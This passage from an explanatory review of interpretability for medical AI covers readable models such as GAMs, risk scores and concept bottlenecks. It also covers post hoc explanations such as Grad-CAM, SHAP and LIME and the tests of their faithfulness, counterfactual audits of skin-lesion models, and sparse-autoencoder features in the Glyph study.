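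The effect of some inputs depends on others. Cancer, for example, raised the predicted risk most in the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues therefore added ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs to the model and drew each pair as a coloured grid.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia data came from a 1990s project to predict which patients needed a hospital bed and which could recover at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. They reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the gap was only about 0.02 on the data that Caruana and colleagues later reused.

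The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide on admission could send asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their risk low.

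As with the chest drains, testing on patients held out of the training data could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients among them had received the same intensive care.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma was protective. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk without anyone knowing. The team chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the same pattern about asthma, a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

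When Caruana and colleagues fitted their GAM with pairwise interactions two decades later, the effect of asthma had its own graph. They describe two repairs, which are to delete the term or to redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either effect. Someone with medical knowledge still had to look at the graphs and realise that these effects made no sense as advice about admission.

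### Editing a curve by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors repair a model's curves without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, smooths it or forces it to rise steadily. The software immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the change affects.

With advice from a physician, the team removed the asthma effect from the pneumonia model. They also raised the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, this second change affected 28 people, turned two correct predictions into false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The affected patients were disproportionately women, since women live longer.

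A second model estimated the risk of sepsis in children. Its risk curve for temperature dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C), possibly because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that a temperature in that range would not keep a sick child from triggering an alert.

These edits rest on clinical judgement and can't be confirmed from the data. Setting the asthma effect to zero gives asthmatic patients an average risk, but their true risk without hospital care is probably well above average. Bad edits are as easy to make as good ones, and one data scientist who tried GAM Changer worried that people could add any relationship they liked. The tool records every change along with the editor's reasons, so an auditor can at least review them.

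### Risk scores

A risk score is short enough to use at the bedside. Its inputs are a handful of facts about the patient, each worth a whole number of points. The clinician adds the points and looks up the corresponding probability in a table.

Doctors have created hundreds of these scores, many by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a program called RiskSLIM that learns them from data. It searches for points between −10 and 10 that make the following total as small as possible:

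prediction error + λ × (number of facts used)

A larger λ produces a score that uses fewer facts, because each extra fact must reduce the error by more to be included. Finding the best score is computationally hard, but the shortcut of rounding logistic regression weights tends to give inaccurate scores.

The main weakness of a score is that it is coarse. It may give everyone between 76 and 79 the same points for age and then jump at 80. When Caruana and colleagues replaced exact measurements with ranges chosen by medical experts, their model's AUC fell by about 0.01. A score can also omit facts that matter only in combination. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two biomarkers that predict a disease only together. A method that screens inputs one by one would discard both.

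### Questions proposed by a language model

Much of what doctors know about a patient is in written notes, and nobody can list every fact that a note might contain. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, use a language model to suggest which facts to look for. Their system, HACHI, works in rounds:

1. The language model extracts key phrases from the notes, and a statistical program finds those most associated with the outcome.
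2. The language model turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness.
3. It answers each question for every patient, and the software keeps the questions that best improve a simple weighted sum.
4. Clinicians and data scientists read the resulting model, object to what looks wrong and change the instructions or the data for the next round.

The team first applied this to children with head injuries, for whom doctors must decide whether a CT scan is worth the radiation. They limited the model to five questions.

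| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually know of only after a scan | Removed patients with earlier scan results or an existing diagnosis |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal score on a coma scale raised the predicted risk | Required each answer to push the risk in the medically expected direction |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other | Gave both campuses equal weight |
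| 4 | 0.91 | The AUCs for the two campuses were now 0.93 and 0.80 | Stopped here |

The first model had the highest AUC but was the least fit for use, because its list of five questions contained a leaked diagnosis. A clinician could spot the leak by reading the list, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept the model.

For comparison, PECARN, the rule doctors most often use for this decision, had an AUC of 0.75 on the same notes. In a second task, predicting kidney injury after surgery, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.73 over three rounds, mostly after the clinicians pointed out that the language model had not accounted for the type of operation. An established score for kidney injury had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66.

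All these results come from stored notes at a single academic centre. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians could answer the final questions themselves, so daily use would not require a language model. But the language model answered them in the tests, and a hurried doctor may answer differently.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model applies a similar idea to images. Given a chest X-ray, for example, a neural network first scores it for each finding on a fixed list, such as fluid around the lung. A second, simpler model then calculates the diagnosis from these scores alone. A radiologist can see the findings behind the diagnosis and, if they disagree about the fluid, correct that score and have the software recalculate. IDx-DR, with its separate lesion detectors, has a comparable structure.

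The concepts that concept bottleneck models learn often lack a clear clinical basis or a stable meaning, according to *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026). One remedy the paper describes is to use findings from radiologists' reports as the concepts, extracting them with phrases that radiologists have defined.

A single score for a finding such as "mass" also can't record the mass's shape, size and position. *ShifaMind* (2026), a study of models that assign diagnosis codes to clinical notes, explains that developers can replace the single number with a longer list of numbers, but that this makes the concept harder for people to inspect.

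### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains its answer by comparing the new image with earlier examples. During training, it selects small patches of the training images as typical of each class. Given a new image, it finds areas that resemble these patches, scores each resemblance and adds up the weighted scores for each class. It outputs the class with the highest total score, along with the matching pairs of patches. In Rudin's example, the network identifies a sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to those of sparrows in the training photographs. A medical version could match part of a scan to a tumour in an earlier patient's scan.

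However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a radiologist can see that it matched two patches but not which shared feature led to the match. That feature might be the texture of a tumour or the contrast setting of a scanner. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, but harder to train.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

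Rudin argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A separate explanation can't match the opaque model everywhere, because if it did, the opaque model would be unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. Her theoretical argument is that many different models will fit a limited dataset almost equally well. She calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. This gives developers a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given disease or that they can find it in reasonable time.

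Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

Rudin proposes a rule for certain high-stakes decisions: nobody may deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This seems easier to defend, since it doesn't assume how the comparison will turn out. It would also counter a commercial incentive that Rudin describes. Companies have little reason to look for readable models, because they can hardly charge for each prediction from a formula that anyone can copy.

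The usual objection to Rudin's argument is that it fails for images and free text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in image recognition and that readability is harder to define there. She uses prototype networks to show that a readable model can perform about as well as an unreadable one, but her example classifies birds, not medical images.

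### How much accuracy a readable model loses

When the input is a table of measurements, the best readable models perform as well as opaque ones, or nearly as well. The table below gives AUCs from two papers. The opaque models are boosted trees, the type Epic used for its second sepsis model.

| Task | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | GAM with pairs, 0.858 | 0.849 |
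| Readmission within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | GAM with pairs, 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Death in intensive care (*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026)) | Logistic regression, 0.823 | 0.855 |

The largest gap, for intensive care, is also the least certain, because the data covered only 2,353 stays and 191 deaths and the margins of error overlap widely. Logistic regression was slightly ahead on a second measure, which puts more weight on finding the few patients who die. A wider comparison across 40 datasets also found only a small loss. Krishnamoorthy's own compact readable model had an average AUC within 0.014 of tuned boosted trees, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts to inspect. The explainable boosting machine, a current form of the GAM with pairs, scored slightly higher than the compact model, but its tables are much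 larger. Sixteen of the datasets are artificial, and the study is not specifically about medicine.

A poorly chosen readable model can perform much worse than a less readable one, though. On one of seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.36 on a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, while boosted trees scored 0.97. A single decision tree, which people can also read, scored 0.93. Developers may have to try several readable designs before they conclude that none is good enough, and some are slow to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to use as few parts as possible took significantly longer to train.

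Newer opaque models may reopen the performance gap with models whose reasoning can be read directly. Tabular foundation models are trained on many tables before they are used on a specific task. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) cites a study in which one of them, TabPFN v2, beat all previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 samples, a range that includes many clinical datasets.

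For images, the evidence on whether readable models lose accuracy is less direct. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, describe each CT scan by its similarity to 376,194 phrases from radiology reports. A linear model uses this description to predict 221 conditions in the patients' records. Its average AUC was 0.709, against 0.662 for CT-CLIP, an image model without the layer of phrases. The two systems differ in other ways, so the phrases may not explain the advantage. An opaque network still computes the similarities, so this result can't show how much accuracy a model would lose if people could follow its reasoning all the way from the pixels.

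Readable models have their weakest record on photographs and X-rays, which are the inputs the established autonomous systems use. The case for a readable model is much stronger for software that works from a patient's age, drugs and laboratory results.

### What a reader still cannot see

A model can be too large to read in full, even when each part is clear. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, each as clear as the asthma graph, but nobody will study them all, so Caruana and colleagues show only the terms that matter most for a given patient. A dangerous pattern that affects few people could go unnoticed.

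The curves also do not show causes. If developers add or remove an input and retrain the model, the other curves can change shape even though the disease has not changed. When a curve links a drug to a higher risk of readmission, the drug may be a sign of severe illness, and a doctor who stops it could harm the patient.

With images, the name of a concept may not match what the network detects. A network that recognises the hospital, as the pneumonia models did, could slightly raise its score for "fluid" on X-rays from a hospital with more pneumonia. The second model would then predict better on the training data, and the radiologist would see only a somewhat high score for fluid. One check is to compare the scores with what experts mark on the scans. When Wu and colleagues did this, scores for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, rose with the volume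 of affected lung (a correlation of 0.58). Scores for lung nodules barely rose with the nodules' volume (0.17). This weak correlation gives little assurance that the nodule label is accurate, although a score for whether nodules are present needn't track their size.

A model can name a finding correctly and still use it as poor evidence for a condition. In Wu and colleagues' system, one phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries was the top-ranked finding for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcified arteries are common in older people, so the phrase may have served as a proxy for age. The researchers then limited the model to findings that clinicians had specified for each condition. This did not reduce accuracy, as the average AUC rose from 0.741 to 0.751 across the 86 conditions for which they could do this.

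## Explanations computed after training: heat maps and feature scores

Developers often pair an opaque model with a post hoc explanation. For an image, this is usually a heat map, and for a table of measurements it is a list of scores, one for each input. Researchers have developed several ways to test whether these explanations are faithful to the model.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods, which explains convolutional networks, a common type of image model. These networks slide small pattern detectors across the image, and each detector records its responses in a grid called a feature map. A large number in the top left of the map means the detector found its pattern in the top left of the image.

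Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia. Grad-CAM explains the score in five steps:

1. It takes the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer and calculates a gradient for every cell. The gradient is how fast the pneumonia score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradient over each map. A positive average means that the map's pattern tends to raise the score.
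3. It multiplies each map by its average and adds the results together, cell by cell.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top as colours.

In symbols, y is the score, Aₖ is feature map number k, and Z is the number of cells in a map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

For example, a network might have only two feature maps. The first responds to cloudy patches and has an average gradient of 0.5. The second responds to sharp edges and has an average gradient of −0.2. A cell with the values 4 and 0 gets a total of 2, so it appears on the heat map. A cell with the values 0 and 5 gets −1, which becomes zero, so it stays uncoloured.

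Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals to show only what supports the diagnosis. Without this step, their maps sometimes also highlighted other objects. But the step also removes evidence against the disease. Nobody checks the patients an autonomous system clears, and a Grad-CAM map for the disease can't show what lowered their scores.

The maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, each map is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells. If a chest X-ray shows an area 35 cm across, each cell covers a 2.5 cm square, which is bigger than many lung nodules. Enlarging the grid produces smooth patches of colour, which make the map look more precise than it is.

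Other methods score individual pixels. Integrated Gradients gradually turns a blank image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. Guided Backpropagation traces the score back through the network to the pixels but discards negative signals at each layer. Its pictures are much sharper than Grad-CAM's.

### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the prediction for a given patient and the average prediction.

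Suppose a sepsis model predicts a risk of 10% with no information about the patient, 30% with only the blood lactate level, 20% with only the heart rate, and 50% with both. How much each input adds depends on which one the model receives first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 30 − 10 = 20 points | 50 − 30 = 20 points |
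| Heart rate first | 50 − 20 = 30 points | 20 − 10 = 10 points |
| Average | 25 points | 15 points |

The two averages add up to the 40-point rise from 10% to 50%. The general formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's prediction using only those inputs. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when input i joins the group. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

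*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) sets out four conditions, and this is the only way to divide a prediction that satisfies them all. The scores add up to the whole difference. Inputs that contribute equally to every group get equal scores. An input that never contributes gets zero. Adding two models together also adds their scores.

The calculation quickly becomes too long, because each extra input doubles the number of groups. Ten inputs form 1,024 groups, and 30 form more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, a version that Lundberg and Lee developed for any kind of model, shortens the calculation by sampling only some of the groups.

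### Correlated inputs

Most models can't run with an input missing. To find out what a model would predict without the lactate level, the software fills in lactate values from other patients and averages the predictions. There are two ways to choose these patients, and they can give different scores.

Suppose a model receives lactate and blood pressure but uses only lactate, predicting a 60% risk if it is high and 20% if it is normal. Half of the patients have high lactate, so the average prediction is 40%. The patients with high lactate also have low blood pressure. For a new patient with both, the feature scores must account for the 20-percentage-point difference between the 60% prediction and the 40% average.

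- **Marginal** Shapley values fill in lactate from all patients at random. Knowing only the blood pressure leaves the prediction at 40%, so blood pressure gets zero and lactate gets all 20 points.
- **Conditional** Shapley values fill in lactate only from patients who also have low blood pressure. All of them have high lactate, so knowing only the blood pressure raises the prediction to 60%. Each input gets 10 points, even though the model never used one of them.

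The marginal version also has a fault, because it treats inputs as unrelated. It can therefore test the model on impossible patients, for instance by combining a weight of 50 kg with the body mass index of someone who weighs 120 kg. The model never saw such patients in training, so its predictions for them may mean little.

Researchers still disagree about whether conditional or marginal Shapley values are right. Aas and colleagues treat conditional values as the true ones and warn that ignoring correlations between features can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends marginal values because they show how the output changes when somebody changes an input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) accepts both, since marginal values describe the model's formula and conditional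 values can reveal hidden dependencies.

The choice should probably depend on who is asking. An investigator who wants to know what the software used for one patient needs marginal values. A regulator who suspects that a model's output tracks patients' race through some other input could learn more from conditional values. But a chart labeled "SHAP" may not make clear which version it shows. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional values, points out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional values but suggested an estimation method that gives marginal ones.

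### Why the scores are not causes

In the sepsis example, lactate's 25 points do not mean that lowering the patient's lactate would reduce the risk by 25 points. High lactate is often a sign of how ill someone is, and lowering it would not cure the infection. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that an input with a high score may be only a proxy for something nobody measured. Shapley values for the pneumonia networks would presumably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. That would have described the networks accurately, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who could go home.

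The scores also depend on the baseline used for comparison. In one of Padmanabhan and colleagues' examples, a heart disease model's prediction for a patient was about 19 percentage points below the average prediction. The type of chest pain lowered the prediction by 15 points, while one feature of the heart tracing raised it by 14. These scores are measured against an average over the whole dataset, and the average patient may not resemble anyone a doctor treats. The scores can also be unstable for patients near the threshold between positive and negative results, whose cases are often the hardest to decide.

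### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains an opaque model's output for a single case by fitting a simple model to imitate it. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the opaque model on each. For an image, it replaces patches with an average of their surroundings. It then fits a weighted sum that imitates the opaque model's outputs on these copies, with the copies closest to the original counting more, and the weights in the sum become the explanation.

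Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from the average for everyone, while LIME compares it with the average for similar cases. For example, age might explain much of a 90-year-old's risk compared with all patients, but little compared with other 90-year-olds.

LIME's weak point is that it weights each altered copy of the input by its similarity to the original, but defines similarity by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting produces Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses it. With LIME's usual weighting, the scores may not add up to the prediction they are meant to explain.

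### Does the explanation depend on the model?

An explanation of a network's outputs should change if the network loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a method that combines the two, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random.

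In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training, so the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in any picture without using a trained model.

People can't reliably spot this problem by looking at the maps. Randomising the model's weights scrambled the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several layers had been randomised. An observer could easily have taken those maps for sensible explanations.

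Later studies made it less certain which methods pass the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each picture and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the correct object and passed. The result depends on the pictures as well as the method, so a developer should repeat the test on the kind of image the product will read. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, and the map could still misrepresent how the model used the image.

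### Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Researchers can also check whether a heat map finds the disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. They scored each map from 0 to 1, with higher scores for covering more of the marked disease and less of everything else. They compared these maps with the output of a network trained specifically to locate the disease, and with an average of the marked areas in earlier patients, which they used as the same map for every patient.

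| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The same fixed map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Seven of the eight methods were worse at finding pneumonia than the fixed map, which contains no information about the patient. Only XRAI did better, but it failed the researchers' version of the random weights test, which means it was not sensitive enough to what the network had learned. Guided Backpropagation passed that test on these X-rays.

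The maps also changed when the researchers trained the same type of network again. XRAI's pneumothorax maps from two such networks had an average similarity of 0.64, on a scale where identical pictures score 1, and every other method scored lower. Two separately trained versions of a product could therefore give the same diagnosis with different explanations. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate disease when the user wants to know its location. This separate network would help a radiologist find the abnormality, but it would not explain the original model's diagnosis.

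*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and each method was scored on how well its heat maps overlapped those outlines. A separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 27% worse than the second group's. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%, and was generally larger for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM did better than the second group on two findings, including consolidation, which tends to cover a large area.

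The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97. But the hottest point on the map lay on the device in only 36% of the X-rays where the model had correctly found one. A reviewer who used these maps to check whether a model was relying on a chest drain might well have concluded that it wasn't.

These tests are seriously limited as measures of faithfulness. If a model diagnoses pneumothorax from the drain, a faithful map will highlight the drain and get a poor score for missing the collapsed lung. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heat map method is responsible for a poor result. Localization tests are still useful because many clinicians will assume that the coloured area is where the disease is.

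Newer studies report very different results depending on what they ask reviewers. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper promotes a rival method, so the researchers had little reason to get the best out of Grad-CAM. In *PulmoX-Net*, by contrast, clinicians found that 95 of 100 Grad-CAM maps at least partly matched the region where they expected the abnormality.

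*PulmoX-Net* used a much looser standard, which was whether the maps were plausible, and its reviewers saw only X-rays that the model had classified correctly. Even so, nine of the 100 maps highlighted something irrelevant in the image, which suggests that the model may sometimes have been right for the wrong reason.

### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change a lot, while removing the lowest-ranked inputs should change it very little.

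Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran both checks on models that read hospital records over time. They trained three types of neural network on each of three tasks, predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). They then compared six explanation methods with one another and with a baseline that picked inputs at random.

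| Method | Beat random selection | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Chefer's method works only on models with attention, a mechanism that calculates how much weight to give the other parts of the record when processing each part. The method combines these weights with gradients. GIM and DeepLIFT also trace effects through the network.

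LIME, one of the best-known methods, failed to beat random selection, a very low standard, in a third of the comparisons. However, the researchers gave LIME only 200 altered copies per case, and it might do better with more.

Fan and colleagues also call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for this work. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Those times are an obstacle for a developer who wants to audit a whole population. But SHAP's 300 hours works out at about eight seconds per case, which is short enough for an investigator looking into one patient's death.

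Removal tests also have a weakness. A record with half its entries missing, or an X-ray with parts blanked out, is unlike the training data, so the model's output may change for that reason alone. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a puzzling result from a test that kept different fractions of each chest X-ray, chosen by the heat map, and recorded the model's prediction score. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, while a random choice of regions scored 0.683. The paper urges caution with the measure because Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused and easier to interpret. But that is a weak reason to doubt the test, since a map can look good and still be unfaithful.

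### Counterfactual image auditing

Heat maps cannot highlight the many image properties that have no particular location, such as colour balance, but counterfactual images can reveal them. A counterfactual image is an altered version of a real one. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a paper on retinal imaging, requires the changes to be minimal, realistic and enough to make the model switch its answer. Anyone comparing the two versions can see what changed the answer.

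The researchers who swapped markers between COVID-19 X-rays had to suspect the markers first. They later worked with dermatologists on an audit that does not need a suspect. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five models that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions. Two were smartphone apps that consumers can use without a doctor. The audit had four stages:

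1. For each model, the researchers trained an image generator to alter photographs of skin so that the model's output changed. They penalised changes that did not affect the output.
2. The generator turned each photograph into a pair of images, one that the model rated benign and one that it rated malignant.
3. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs without knowing which image was which. They said which looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed in their own words.
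4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction it moved the output.

All five models relied on some of the same signs as dermatologists. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference, and it nearly always shifted the output toward malignant. The number of colours in the lesion also affected the output.

The models also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and brown spots. Some of these could carry a little medical information, since brown spots may reflect years of sun exposure, but the overall pinkness of the image almost certainly carries none. To confirm that pinkness affected the models' results, DeGrave and colleagues changed the colour of 20,260 photographs by computer and ran the models again. Pinker photographs looked more benign to one model, DeepDerm, and more malignant to one of the apps, Scanoma.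 A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a user's result, in a direction that depends on the product.

Darker skin around the lesion pushed all five models towards a malignant prediction. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting, because the generator can mix the two. Either could lead to worse results for patients with dark skin, as cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

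Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other models were more accurate.

Developers could use this kind of audit to find faults before paying for trials at several hospitals. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a training set in which many melanomas happened to be on hairy skin. A developer who learned this could correct the data. Regulators could use the findings to decide what a maker's test data must include, such as photographs with varied lighting and skin tones. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) later applied counterfactual images to models that read tissue samples.

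The audit is much harder to carry out than a marker swap because it needs a new generator for each model, many hours of specialists' time, and access to the model's weights, which the developers of several other dermatology models refused to provide. It can also reveal only differences that a dermatologist can see and describe, so it would probably miss patterns that people don't notice, like those the networks seem to have used to recognise patients' race.

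### What a reviewer can learn from a heat map

A heat map that highlights the right place is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what the model responded to there. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumothorax and the map highlights the patient's lower left lung. That area may contain the edge of the collapsed lung, a rib and the end of a chest drain, and the map would look the same whichever of these the model had responded to. Similarly, on a photograph of a mole, the map may highlight the whole mole whether the model responded to its colour, border or texture. To find out what the model detected in a region, researchers have to study its internal features, for example with sparse autoencoders.

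Some papers claim more than heat maps can show. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* presents heat maps of representative tissue samples as "human-auditable evidence" that its model attends to diagnostically relevant structures. The maps may well show that the model responds to areas full of tumour cells, but they can't show whether it responds to the cells themselves or to something else, such as how darkly the laboratory stained them.

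An autonomous system has no clinician to look at its heat maps, but its maker could program it to refer a case to a person whenever the hottest part of the map lies outside the lungs. This rule might catch a model that responds to a metal token beside the patient, but it would miss one that responds to a chest drain, because the drain lies over the lung.

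## Internal features and stated reasoning of medical AI models

Heat maps and feature scores connect a model's output to its inputs. Two newer kinds of explanation concern the steps in between. Researchers with access to a network can look for recognisable concepts in its internal activity, and a language model can write out its reasoning. Written reasoning is much easier to get, since anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but it is also easier to mistake for a faithful explanation.

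### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a network processes a scan, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its internal activity. A single number rarely stands for one medical finding, because networks tend to spread each finding over many numbers and use each number for several findings. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the list as a set of features, most of which are zero for any one patient.

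If x is the internal activity, the autoencoder calculates:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line turns the activity into features f, and ReLU replaces any negative feature with zero. The second line tries to rebuild the original activity from the features. Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, and bₑ and b_d are constants. Training adjusts all four to make this total as small as possible across many patients:

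‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Suppose the activity has only two numbers. A scan with fluid around the lung gives (2, 2), and a scan with a chest drain gives (2, −2). The first number is the same for both, so it can't distinguish them. An autoencoder could learn one feature equal to half the sum of the numbers and another equal to half their difference. The fluid scan then has features (2, 0) and the drain scan has (0, 2), so each feature stands for one finding. The sum and difference of the features are the original two numbers.

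### Naming the features in Glyph

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so somebody has to name them and check the names. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) automated both steps, using abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They trained the autoencoders on data from 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital and tested them on 3,667 other patients there, 17,224 at a community hospital and 6,085 at the Mayo Clinic.

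Foundation models first turned each scan, report or set of laboratory results into a list of between 768 and 4,096 numbers. Glyph's autoencoders keep the 40 highest-scoring features for each list and set the rest to zero, instead of using the penalty λ. They found 4,285 features in total. The researchers kept the 397 that predicted at least one of 141 diseases one to four years later, and named them as follows:

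1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, reads the records of 20 patients with a high value for the feature and 20 with a value at or near zero. It writes one sentence on what sets the first group apart.
2. Gemini then gets this sentence and the shuffled records of 40 new patients, half of whom have the feature, and sorts them into two groups.
3. The researchers call the feature interpretable if Gemini sorts at least 75% of the patients correctly. Guessing would get about half of them right.

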